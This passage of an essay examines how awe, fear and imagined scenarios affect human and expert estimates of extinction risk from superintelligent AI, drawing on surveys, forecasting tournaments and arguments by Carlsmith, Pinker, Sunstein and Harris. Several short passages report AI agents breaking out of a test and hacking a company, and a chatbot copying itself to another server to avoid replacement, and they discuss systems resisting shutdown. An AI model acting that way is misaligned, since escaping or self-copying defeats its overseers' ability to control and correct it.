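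Imagining AI as a god could raise or lower a person's estimate of the risk. Suppose Joan's 2% estimate of extinction risk comes from a 40% chance that someone builds a superintelligent system by 2100 and a 5% chance that it then wipes out humanity. Awe makes her almost certain that the system will arrive, so she raises the 40% to 90%. If she imagines a god that doesn't care about people, she might also raise the 5% to 50%, which makes the total risk 45%. She might instead cut the 5% to 1% if she imagines a kind god, and the total would fall to 0.9%.

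People could easily imagine a superintelligent machine that is kind. The orthogonality thesis in AI ethics holds that a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants, on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. The results suggest that people don't judge intelligence and morality separately. If admiration for a machine's intelligence makes the machine seem trustworthy, awe could make people feel safe even when they know nothing about its goals.

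Believing that a machine is unstoppable might also make people give up on preventing the danger, though feeling powerless doesn't always make people passive. *Strengthened social ties in disasters* links threat-based awe to feeling powerless, and that feeling to seeing people as dependent on one another. Someone with that view might find an international treaty more appealing. Awe could also make a challenge seem more or less manageable. Le, Saltsman and colleagues found that after feeling awe, people who looked at themselves from a distance thought a stressful task more manageable, while people absorbed in their own point of view thought it less so.

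### The god scenario

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), written for AI Impacts, the economist Michael Wulfsohn describes an experience close to threat-based awe. He had become convinced that a superintelligent machine would arrive suddenly, within decades, and have complete power over humanity. The idea terrified him, and everyday life seemed to stop mattering. When he saw a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection, he thought of how helpless humans might one day be. But the idea of something "so sublimely intelligent" also excited him tremendously.

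If asked, Wulfsohn would have put the probability of this scenario well below 50%. Yet it dominated his thinking, and alternatives such as slow progress or direct human control seemed much less real. He says he could set the feeling aside when estimating probabilities, but it still influenced which ideas he had and how he wanted to spend his time. So awe may change what people think about without changing the probability they would report. Over several years, that could affect their estimates too, because someone who thinks about only one scenario will find arguments about that scenario and few about the others.

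He escaped by doing research that made him imagine other scenarios in detail. Talking to people with different views also helped, as did reading sceptical journalism, though he disagreed with most of it. He admits he wanted the other scenarios to be more likely, partly because he thought he could contribute more in them. His escape may therefore have been as emotional as his original conviction.

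Wulfsohn's memories can't show that awe caused his worry, because he had also learned about superintelligence from a gripping blog post, he valued intelligence highly, and famous people shared his concern. He suspects that awe has influenced many people in AI safety, but says he has no basis for concluding that it has led them to bad decisions. Awe also brought him into the field, and may have brought others.

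### Punishment and salvation

Some people with no religion also imagine AI as godlike. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Under this idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk, the superintelligence could bring the dead back as simulations and torment them forever. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of the idea, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

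Forum members noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving could be infinite. Some said they had heard it before at Sunday school. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views.

The basilisk argument assumes a superintelligence with unlimited power and a single, known purpose. Someone who thinks a superintelligence might just as well punish people for helping to create it has no reason to obey the basilisk, but a frightened reader may not think of this objection. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, since there could be many gods with conflicting demands.

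Hope can take a religious form too. An anthropologist who studied the forum also went to a two-day conference in Britain for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Speakers looked forward to the end of suffering and a future in space. When she said their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like religious talk about a deity, they strongly denied it.

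About 60 people attended the conference, and the comparison with religion is one observer's interpretation. Even if she is right, a belief that resembles religion or comes from a novel can still be true. The resemblance is a good reason to check whether an argument assumes that superintelligent AI would have unlimited power or is certain to arrive, but the argument may still work without those assumptions.

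### Awe at present AI

People seem to feel less awe at AI's creations than at human ones. Columbia Business School describes five studies by Rebecca Ponce de Leon and Mike White in which people looked at art or read a poem. Some believed a person had made the work, and others believed an AI system had. The works were identical, but people who thought AI had made them felt less awe and less empathy. In some cases they were also less likely to give money after seeing a picture of human hardship.

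Ponce de Leon and White think that people stop looking for a deeper meaning in a work when they believe no human mind is behind it. Without that search, nothing prompts them to revise their understanding of the world. If so, people may find it hard to feel awe at a superintelligent AI they think of as mindless, but easy if they imagine it as a mind.

Awe at a poem is different from awe at the machine that wrote it. A reader could find the poem dull and still be astonished that a machine can write at all. Ponce de Leon and White's results concern the artwork, so they can't show how people would react to a machine whose abilities astonished them. In October 2018, when the company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, many people on Twitter responded with fear and jokes about *Terminator*. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that watching a machine do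 something remarkable can affect people in a way that its products don't.

### An experiment on awe and superintelligence

No experiment appears to have measured whether awe changes people's estimates of the risk from superintelligence. Coelho and colleagues' survey about the singularity comes close to the subject, but they did not try to make anyone feel awe.

A researcher could randomly assign people to watch an awe-inspiring video or a neutral one, neither about AI, so that viewers learn nothing about the technology. Half of each group would then read a strong argument that superintelligence is dangerous, and half would read a weak one, such as AI Impacts' claim about music production. If awe makes people think more carefully, the strong argument's advantage over the weak one should be larger in the awe group. If awe makes people treat machines as gods, even the weak argument might make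 superintelligence seem unstoppable.

The researcher would need to ask separately how likely such a system is to be built, how likely it would then be to cause extinction, whether anyone could stop it, and what goals it would have. Joan's figures show that a person's overall estimate of the risk could stay low even while the machine came to seem far more powerful. Participants would also report how worried they were and how much priority they gave the problem, and would answer Yaden's questionnaire, with added questions about threat and powerlessness. Their answers would show whether the video, unlike the Eiffel Tower story, really produced awe, and whether it made people feel any need to revise their understanding.

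Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 390 people in each. Testing whether awe widens the gap between strong and weak arguments by the same amount would take about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. A second experiment could compare a dramatic demonstration of an AI system with a plain description of the same abilities. This would be closer to how people encounter powerful machines, but the researcher would have to check that both groups had learned the same facts.

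## Experts' estimates and experts' feelings

AI researchers know far more than the public about how AI systems work, but none of them has seen a superintelligent one either, and their estimates of the danger differ widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

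### From 0.38% to 10%

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues asked 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other existential risks and 89 superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Mandel compares their answers with those of 912 college graduates. AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of AI researchers a broader question, which covers both extinction and a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and sets no deadline. The table gives the median answers.

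| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| College graduates, alongside the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts on other existential risks, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, at any time | 5% |
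| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, at any time | 10% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups ranked the threats in much the same way. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear technology (0.074%), and the AI experts' estimate for AI was about five times the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear technology (0.55%). The AI experts disagreed among themselves more than the other groups did. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

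AI Impacts' latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median only just reached 10%, since 51% of the researchers gave at least that figure across three versions of the question.

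About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, or less likely because they were busier. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where it looks for names. The average can depend heavily on who answers. Kestin and Soares point out that their Harvard audience gave an average of 50.5% before the talk, about three times the researchers' average in 2023, though they had also worded the question differently.

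Critics also argue that the wording of AI Impacts' question makes the danger look greater than researchers believe it is, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Wording clearly matters elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines were as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, though the two sound nearly the same. Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive to wording, since the three versions together averaged 18.2%, almost exactly the same as the general version alone. But all three versions raised the subject of extinction. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 of their colleagues an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at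 10% and still worry more about something else, as many voters seem to.

Other surveys cover smaller disasters. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (a million deaths would count as one) within five years, and five of them more than 10% even if governments and companies took practical precautions. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI killing at least a tenth of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The journalists call the institute's surveys the best they know of, and conclude that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

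Some of the institute's numbers are not probabilities of an event. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the paper that presents the institute's panel of AI experts, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which was later corrected. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

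A median also leaves out people who refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to make an estimate (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

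### A tool or an agent

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, to find out why experts disagree. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, expecting that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

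This difference matters because a system with a goal, unlike a spreadsheet, might resist being switched off, since it can't achieve its goal while it is off. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the respondents knew that term well or fairly well.

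The most striking result concerned another term, "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are becoming more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with the term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some sceptics may know too little about the safety research to have considered and rejected it.

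I'd be careful with that 15%, though, because it is only about four of the roughly 26 people (23% of the 111) who were familiar with the term.

About ten of the 111 were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and as a group they firmly rejected the idea that people can always switch an AI off. If all ten knew the term and none agreed with the statement, then four of the other 16 people who knew the term agreed (25%), compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

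People also choose what they read, and those who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety than those who think the subject is silly. People who know a lot of astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that is no evidence that astrology works. A sceptic could also use Field's reasoning to argue the opposite, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods.

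If people disagree because some of them lack knowledge, giving them information should reduce the disagreement. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages, which included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news story that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account raised it no more than the others did. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the final questions, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The passages also took only a few minutes to read, too little time to learn a field.

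Knowledge may explain some of the gap, but selection could explain much of it. The two camps are also less separate than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Experts and the public

The public often dreads technologies that experts consider fairly safe, and nuclear power is the usual example. Mandel found no such gap for AI, since the college graduates' estimate of 2% was close to the AI experts' 3%. He concluded that the basis for this agreement was "obscure".

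The agreement between the public's estimate and the experts' may not mean much. When researchers changed the format of the question, the public's median fell to 1 in 30 million, so the match may depend on asking for a percentage. An engineer might arrive at 2% by estimating how likely each step towards disaster is, while a graduate who has seen a few films might just pick a small number that isn't zero. The graduate may also have heard the engineer's number on the news, in which case the public's answer would not independently support the experts'.

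Experts expect more benefit from AI than the public does. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Under the affect heuristic, people who like a technology tend to think it safer, so the experts should have given lower estimates of extinction risk than the public. In the tournament, they did not. This is some evidence that experts' estimates depend on more than whether they like AI, although Pew and the tournament's organisers asked different experts.

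### When the gut lags behind the argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the danger from AI in 2013. After reading more he came to take it seriously, but it still didn't feel real. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but for AI he could come up only with "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at picturing. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes meeting many people in the same position, who accepted the argument but still felt that life would go on as normal.

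Carlsmith used to treat this calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, partly because gut feelings often lag behind what people know. A recruit may expect the trenches to be horrible and still find, when he gets there, that he hadn't really believed it. Carlsmith noticed something similar in himself in 2023, when researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town. Seeing the paper made him feel more strongly that we might all be living in a simulation, even though a year earlier, if asked, he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such a thing.

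Probability theory limits how far people should expect their own beliefs to move. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For a single piece of evidence E that may or may not appear,

P(catastrophe) = P(E) × P(catastrophe if E) + P(not E) × P(catastrophe if not E)

Suppose an engineer puts the risk at 1%. She thinks there is an even chance that within five years an AI system will carry out a year-long research project by itself, and she expects that seeing this would raise her estimate to 20%. Even if not seeing it would lower her estimate to zero, the average of her two possible future estimates is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0%, or 10%, so her estimate should already be at least that high. If not seeing it would leave her at 1%, the average is 10.5%.

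The chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size can't exceed 1/x. Someone who really puts the risk of doom at 1% can allow at most a 5% chance that their estimate will ever reach 20%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can allow at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith thinks he broke the rule himself. His 2021 report put the risk by 2070 at 5%, but it gave only a 65% chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of system by then, which implied a risk of about 8% if someone did. He realised he expected to feel much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing a machine that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion.

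The rule allows people to predict which way their estimates will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. A mile downstream she will learn whether there is a waterfall. Her estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 10% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, which average out to the 8% she started with. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive, and probably to be safe, is in a similar position. She can expect her worry to grow as the arrival gets closer, but only by a little. If her estimate jumps to 50% when superintelligence arrives as she expected, something is wrong with either the old estimate or the new one.

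AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will surpass people have kept getting earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Each survey had different respondents, and most of the shift came between 2022 and 2023, so one surprise, the success of ChatGPT, could account for it. The trend therefore doesn't necessarily show that researchers should have foreseen the change.

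The weak point in Carlsmith's argument is the assumption that the future self will be the better judge. He gives the example of a passenger with a phobia of flying who knows she will feel certain of a crash once she boards. She shouldn't raise her estimate today, because her fear won't be based on evidence. The engineer can raise her 1%, decide that her 20% would be an overreaction to an impressive demonstration, or admit that she doesn't really think the demonstration is that likely. The rule shows that her numbers conflict, but not which one she should change. Carlsmith usually sides with his future self, who will have seen more, and would also do so if that self turned out to be calmer.

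Closing the gap between estimates and feelings can hurt. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, is a first-person account of coming to accept both the danger from AI and the certainty of death on a gut level at about the same time. It describes the harms as well as the benefits. Carlsmith himself warns that making a catastrophe vivid isn't always good for people.

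### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that modern AI depends on, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an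 unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

These warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If 5,000 people work on the most advanced systems and only 1% think extinction is likely, that is still 50 people who might resign or speak to a reporter, while the press would have little reason to cover the other 4,950. The warnings also weren't independent, since Hubinger was responding to Coxon, and Hinton seems to have been agreeing with a figure already in circulation.

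Coxon's resignation is evidence that he was sincere. He was responding to the suspicion that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, and he had less reason to advertise the company's products after leaving it. But sincere people are often wrong. Insiders may have seen unreleased systems, which would be a good reason to listen to them, especially if they described what they had seen.

The surveys help here because they also include researchers who never speak to the press. In December 2024, long before any of these warnings, about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' sample put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more, so the September alarm can't have caused their worry. Hubinger's figure is still more alarming than theirs because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey question had no deadline.

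In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said they would be most optimistic if progress were slower, and another 34% if it were faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have become keener to slow down since then, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

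### What researchers feel

The warnings are weaker evidence of researchers' emotions than the headlines imply. Coxon said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He also said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which sounds like the gap Carlsmith describes. Both remarks are one man's impression of his colleagues. His own posts express blame at least as clearly as fear, and in Lerner and Keltner's experiments blame was associated with anger, which tended to lower people's estimates of risk. Nobody can tell from a few posts which emotion he felt, or whether it came before or after his estimate.

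None of the expert surveys described here measured fear, awe or how clearly people could picture a catastrophe. AI Impacts did ask researchers how concerned they were about various outcomes over the next thirty years, and 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But "concern" is as ambiguous in an expert survey as in a public poll. Field's vivid passage came closest to testing how imagery affects experts, but Field recorded what they believed afterwards without asking what they had pictured or felt.

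The remaining evidence comes from personal accounts, which differ. Wulfsohn was gripped by a scenario he thought probably would not happen, while Carlsmith stayed calm about a danger he took seriously. Researchers' feelings may be pushing their estimates up if most are like Wulfsohn, or holding them down if most are like Carlsmith. Asking a few hundred researchers to give a probability and rate their fear would at least show which kind is more common.

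## Do these responses make risk assessment better or worse?

Some writers think fear and vivid images make people overestimate the risk from superintelligence. Others think people underestimate it because they can't picture or feel the danger. A third group thinks people can learn things about a danger from their feelings that they can't learn from a probability.

### Fear and bad laws

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002), the legal scholar who coined the term, argues that governments need institutions to stop ungrounded fears from becoming policy. His examples include American responses to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax.

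Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, expect fear to cause too much precaution rather than too little, because modern life is fairly safe and so most terrible events are very unlikely. Someone who responds only to how bad an event would be will usually overreact.

Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* adds other causes. People hate losing what they have, they trust nature more than human inventions, and they forget that preventing one harm can cause another. Politicians and interest groups exploit these tendencies. A public frightened of superintelligence might, for instance, demand a ban on advanced AI without considering the medicines it would delay.

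After reviewing Paul Slovic's research on dread, Sunstein (2001) concludes in *The Laws of Fear* that the law should be based on statistics instead of public feeling. That can work for a waste dump, where officials can measure the chemicals and count the cancers nearby, but nobody can collect similar data on superintelligence. The observation that terrible events are usually very unlikely also comes from a world without superintelligent machines, so it may not hold once they exist.

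Sunstein thinks fear is sometimes justified. In *Paralyzing Principle* he accepts spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, though he adds that anyone who tried to guard against every possible harm could do nothing. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* he says that people also neglect looming disasters, and that reminding them of past ones can help.

A review of *Laws of Fear* in *America* magazine objects to dismissing one risk because others are larger. Smoking and drinking kill far more Americans than industrial toxins do, but by the review's figures, toxins still kill over 60,000 a year.

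### Do people imagine machines in their own image?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people fear superintelligence because they project a human drive onto machines. In an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. That ability doesn't determine the goal. He argues that humans want to dominate rivals and gather resources because their intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers could build a machine with the same intelligence and none of the ambition. Pinker compares the fear of ambitious machines to worrying that jets will start carrying off cattle because they fly better than eagles.

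Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that if people had evolved from elephants, they might associate intelligence with cooperation instead of dominance.

Pinker also thinks people imagine intelligence as a magic potion that can solve any problem. A real system has to test its ideas against the world, and thinking faster doesn't make the experiments run faster. To improve its own chips, it would need factories, power and human help. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that gloomy predictions overlook the laws and institutions people use to control technology. He says disaster stories are easy to invent in the "probability-free zone of our imaginations".

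Many people who worry about superintelligence accept Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals, and their worry partly depends on it. If the two are separate, intelligence brings neither a wish to dominate nor kindness, and a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Pinker's argument works well against the fear of a machine that hates people, as in *Terminator*, but it doesn't answer the fear of a machine whose plans people happen to obstruct.

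He also thinks the stories used to illustrate that fear are self-refuting. In one, engineers tell a machine to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and it floods a town to do so. Such stories only work, he argues, if the engineers are brilliant enough to build the machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and if the machine can do almost anything except understand what they meant.

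But it's possible to understand an instruction without caring about it. An embezzling accountant, for example, knows what her clients want. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, though it depends on how careful companies are and on whether their tests work.

Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build a general AI, and he noted that no program had tried to take over its laboratory. Several companies now pursue general AI openly, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Their escape is a reason to doubt that testing such systems will always be safe, though it doesn't show that they wanted power.

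Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) argues that people fear a machine that wants things, not one that merely knows a lot. It describes a July 2025 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton talked about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it, and compares him to someone telling a ghost story by torchlight. But anyone trying to switch off a system that has copied itself faces the same problem whether or not the system wanted to survive.

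### Skynet and the finite pool of worry

Films can make a threat more frightening without providing any evidence about it. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply to some threats the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the quality that makes people treat a leader as if he had superhuman powers. In their view, Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, is charismatic, but climate change isn't, because people in rich countries experience it mostly as bad weather. Conservation has a similar problem, because people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

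Agar and Vilaça distinguish "intrinsic" causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, from "extrinsic" ones, which change how much people worry without providing evidence. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, is an extrinsic cause of worry about fungi. A scientific paper showing that the fungus had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça suspect that ChatGPT's achievements gave people a good reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but that Skynet has made them worry more than they should.

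However, Agar and Vilaça deliberately don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. If the danger is greater than most people think, Skynet may have brought their worry closer to the right level. Agar and Vilaça accept that a film can do this for climate change. *The Day After Tomorrow* drew attention to the subject with a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously.

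They also argue that worrying too much about Skynet has a downside, because the psychologist Elke Weber has suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry". If she is right, someone who worries more about superintelligence will worry less about something else, perhaps climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test this, because it suddenly gave nearly everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the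 world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

People did talk about the climate less once the pandemic began. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064% over the next six months. About 1.5% of tweets in those six months contained "covid". If those tweets had displaced all other subjects equally, the figure for "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Many tweets about the pandemic probably used other words, and the climate protests of 2019 may have made the earlier figure unusually high, but climate change still seems to have lost proportionally more attention than other subjects did on average.

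Sisco, Constantino, Elke Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19 and gave it more attention, they gave climate change less attention but did not worry about it less.

The evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites some studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues also asked how serious and how real people thought climate change was, and people can still think a problem is serious when it worries them less. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival theory, that fear of one danger makes people more worried about others.

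Attention seems more limited than worry. Agar and Vilaça could therefore make the weaker complaint that talk of Skynet takes up newspaper space and lawmakers' time, even if it doesn't make people worry less about other things. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about AI catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about AI's present harms.

Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance" to make worry more rational. A travel insurer lists the ways a holiday could go wrong, from lost luggage to kidnapping, before setting a price. Agar and Vilaça want people from many cultures to list as many causes of extinction as they can before anyone decides how much to worry about each. This could reveal dangers that Hollywood has ignored. But breaking a risk into specific causes also tends to raise people's estimates of it, so a long list might leave people with several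 exaggerated fears instead of one.

### When nobody feels afraid

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks people feel too little about the risk from AI. In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he predicts that most of his audience will find the destruction of humanity by AI "kind of cool", though they wouldn't enjoy hearing that their grandchildren were likely to starve in a famine. He says that people find death fun to think about when it sounds like science fiction, and admits that he can't summon the appropriate emotion either. He also borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people would feel some urgency if aliens announced they would arrive in fifty years, yet researchers offer the same fifty years as a reason not to worry about superintelligence.

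Harris argues that fear would be appropriate. He assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. To illustrate what could follow, he describes a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers but a million times faster, which would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week.

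Harris's assumptions support the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but they don't show that it will be dangerous. To argue that it will be, he adds that even a slight difference between a very capable machine's goals and ours could destroy us, much as builders who have nothing against ants destroy an anthill in their way. Experts disagree about how likely such a difference is and whether engineers could correct it in time.

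Harris also says it is very difficult to see how AI won't destroy us. A sceptic who can't see how it would destroy us is reasoning in the same way. Harris shouldn't expect a catastrophe just because he can't picture how people would avoid it, any more than Joan, the garden-centre owner, should feel safe just because she can't picture one.

Harris's complaint also needs updating. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. But very few voters had treated AI as a leading issue that spring, so Harris could still say that people's feelings don't match what they claim to believe.

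Greenberg (2023), in *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined*, interviews Darren McKee, who wrote *Uncontrollable*, a book on superintelligence. McKee thinks many people go from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't happen" without noticing. Most would reject this reasoning if someone pointed it out, but they seldom check it. AI is harder to picture than a fire or an asteroid because it has no single form, and it improves faster than people can intuitively follow.

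McKee also argues that nobody can stay neutral, because refusing to judge the risk in practice means siding with those who see no need to act. He recommends "foresight", exploring several plausible futures instead of giving one event a probability and a date. This closely resembles imagination insurance, but McKee wants people to take AI more seriously, while Agar and Vilaça want them to think less about Skynet.

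Greenberg argues that without a specific story about the danger, people have only abstractions, but any such story will probably be wrong, and critics can fairly attack it. McKee agrees, and suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Films don't solve the problem. McKee finds that seeing *Terminator* leads some people to accept the danger and others to dismiss it.

### What feelings can reveal

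The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotion can improve judgments about risk, because sympathy, indignation and fear help people notice morally important facts, such as who bears a risk, whether they agreed to it and who profits. Slovic similarly holds that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts who think mainly in terms of expected deaths. People who dread a hazard because nobody asked them to accept it are responding to their lack of consent, which a count of deaths leaves out.

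Suppose Joan's son takes up a sport that gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year. Then a factory opens next door and exposes him to another risk of the same size. Joan is furious about the factory but not about the sport, because her son chose the sport, while the factory's owners make money by endangering him without asking. Her anger doesn't mean she has misjudged the odds. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of causing extinction could likewise object to it more strongly than to a natural risk of the same size, because a few companies are imposing the risk on everyone else.

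People's feelings seem to influence what they want governments to do. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of how people saw the coronavirus and climate change, found that those who perceived a greater threat more strongly supported government research on reducing it, even after accounting for their politics and how effective they thought action would be. But ratings of threat and dread were so closely related that they formed a single dimension, which suggests that people may not separate how large they think a danger is from how bad it feels.

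Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the quality that the emotion attributes to it. Fear treats its object as dangerous, so it fits a cobra but not a harmless grass snake. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish fit from whether an emotion is morally good or useful. Amusement can fit a cruel joke even if it would be wrong to laugh. A climber's fear on a narrow ledge fits her situation, but she might be safer without it because it makes her hands shake.

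The same distinction applies to superintelligence. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) describes public fear as a harm that governments should reduce if the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. Fear could do harm, and even lead to bad laws, while still being a reasonable response to a real danger. Equally, a campaigner who shows that fear would make people act hasn't shown that the danger is real.

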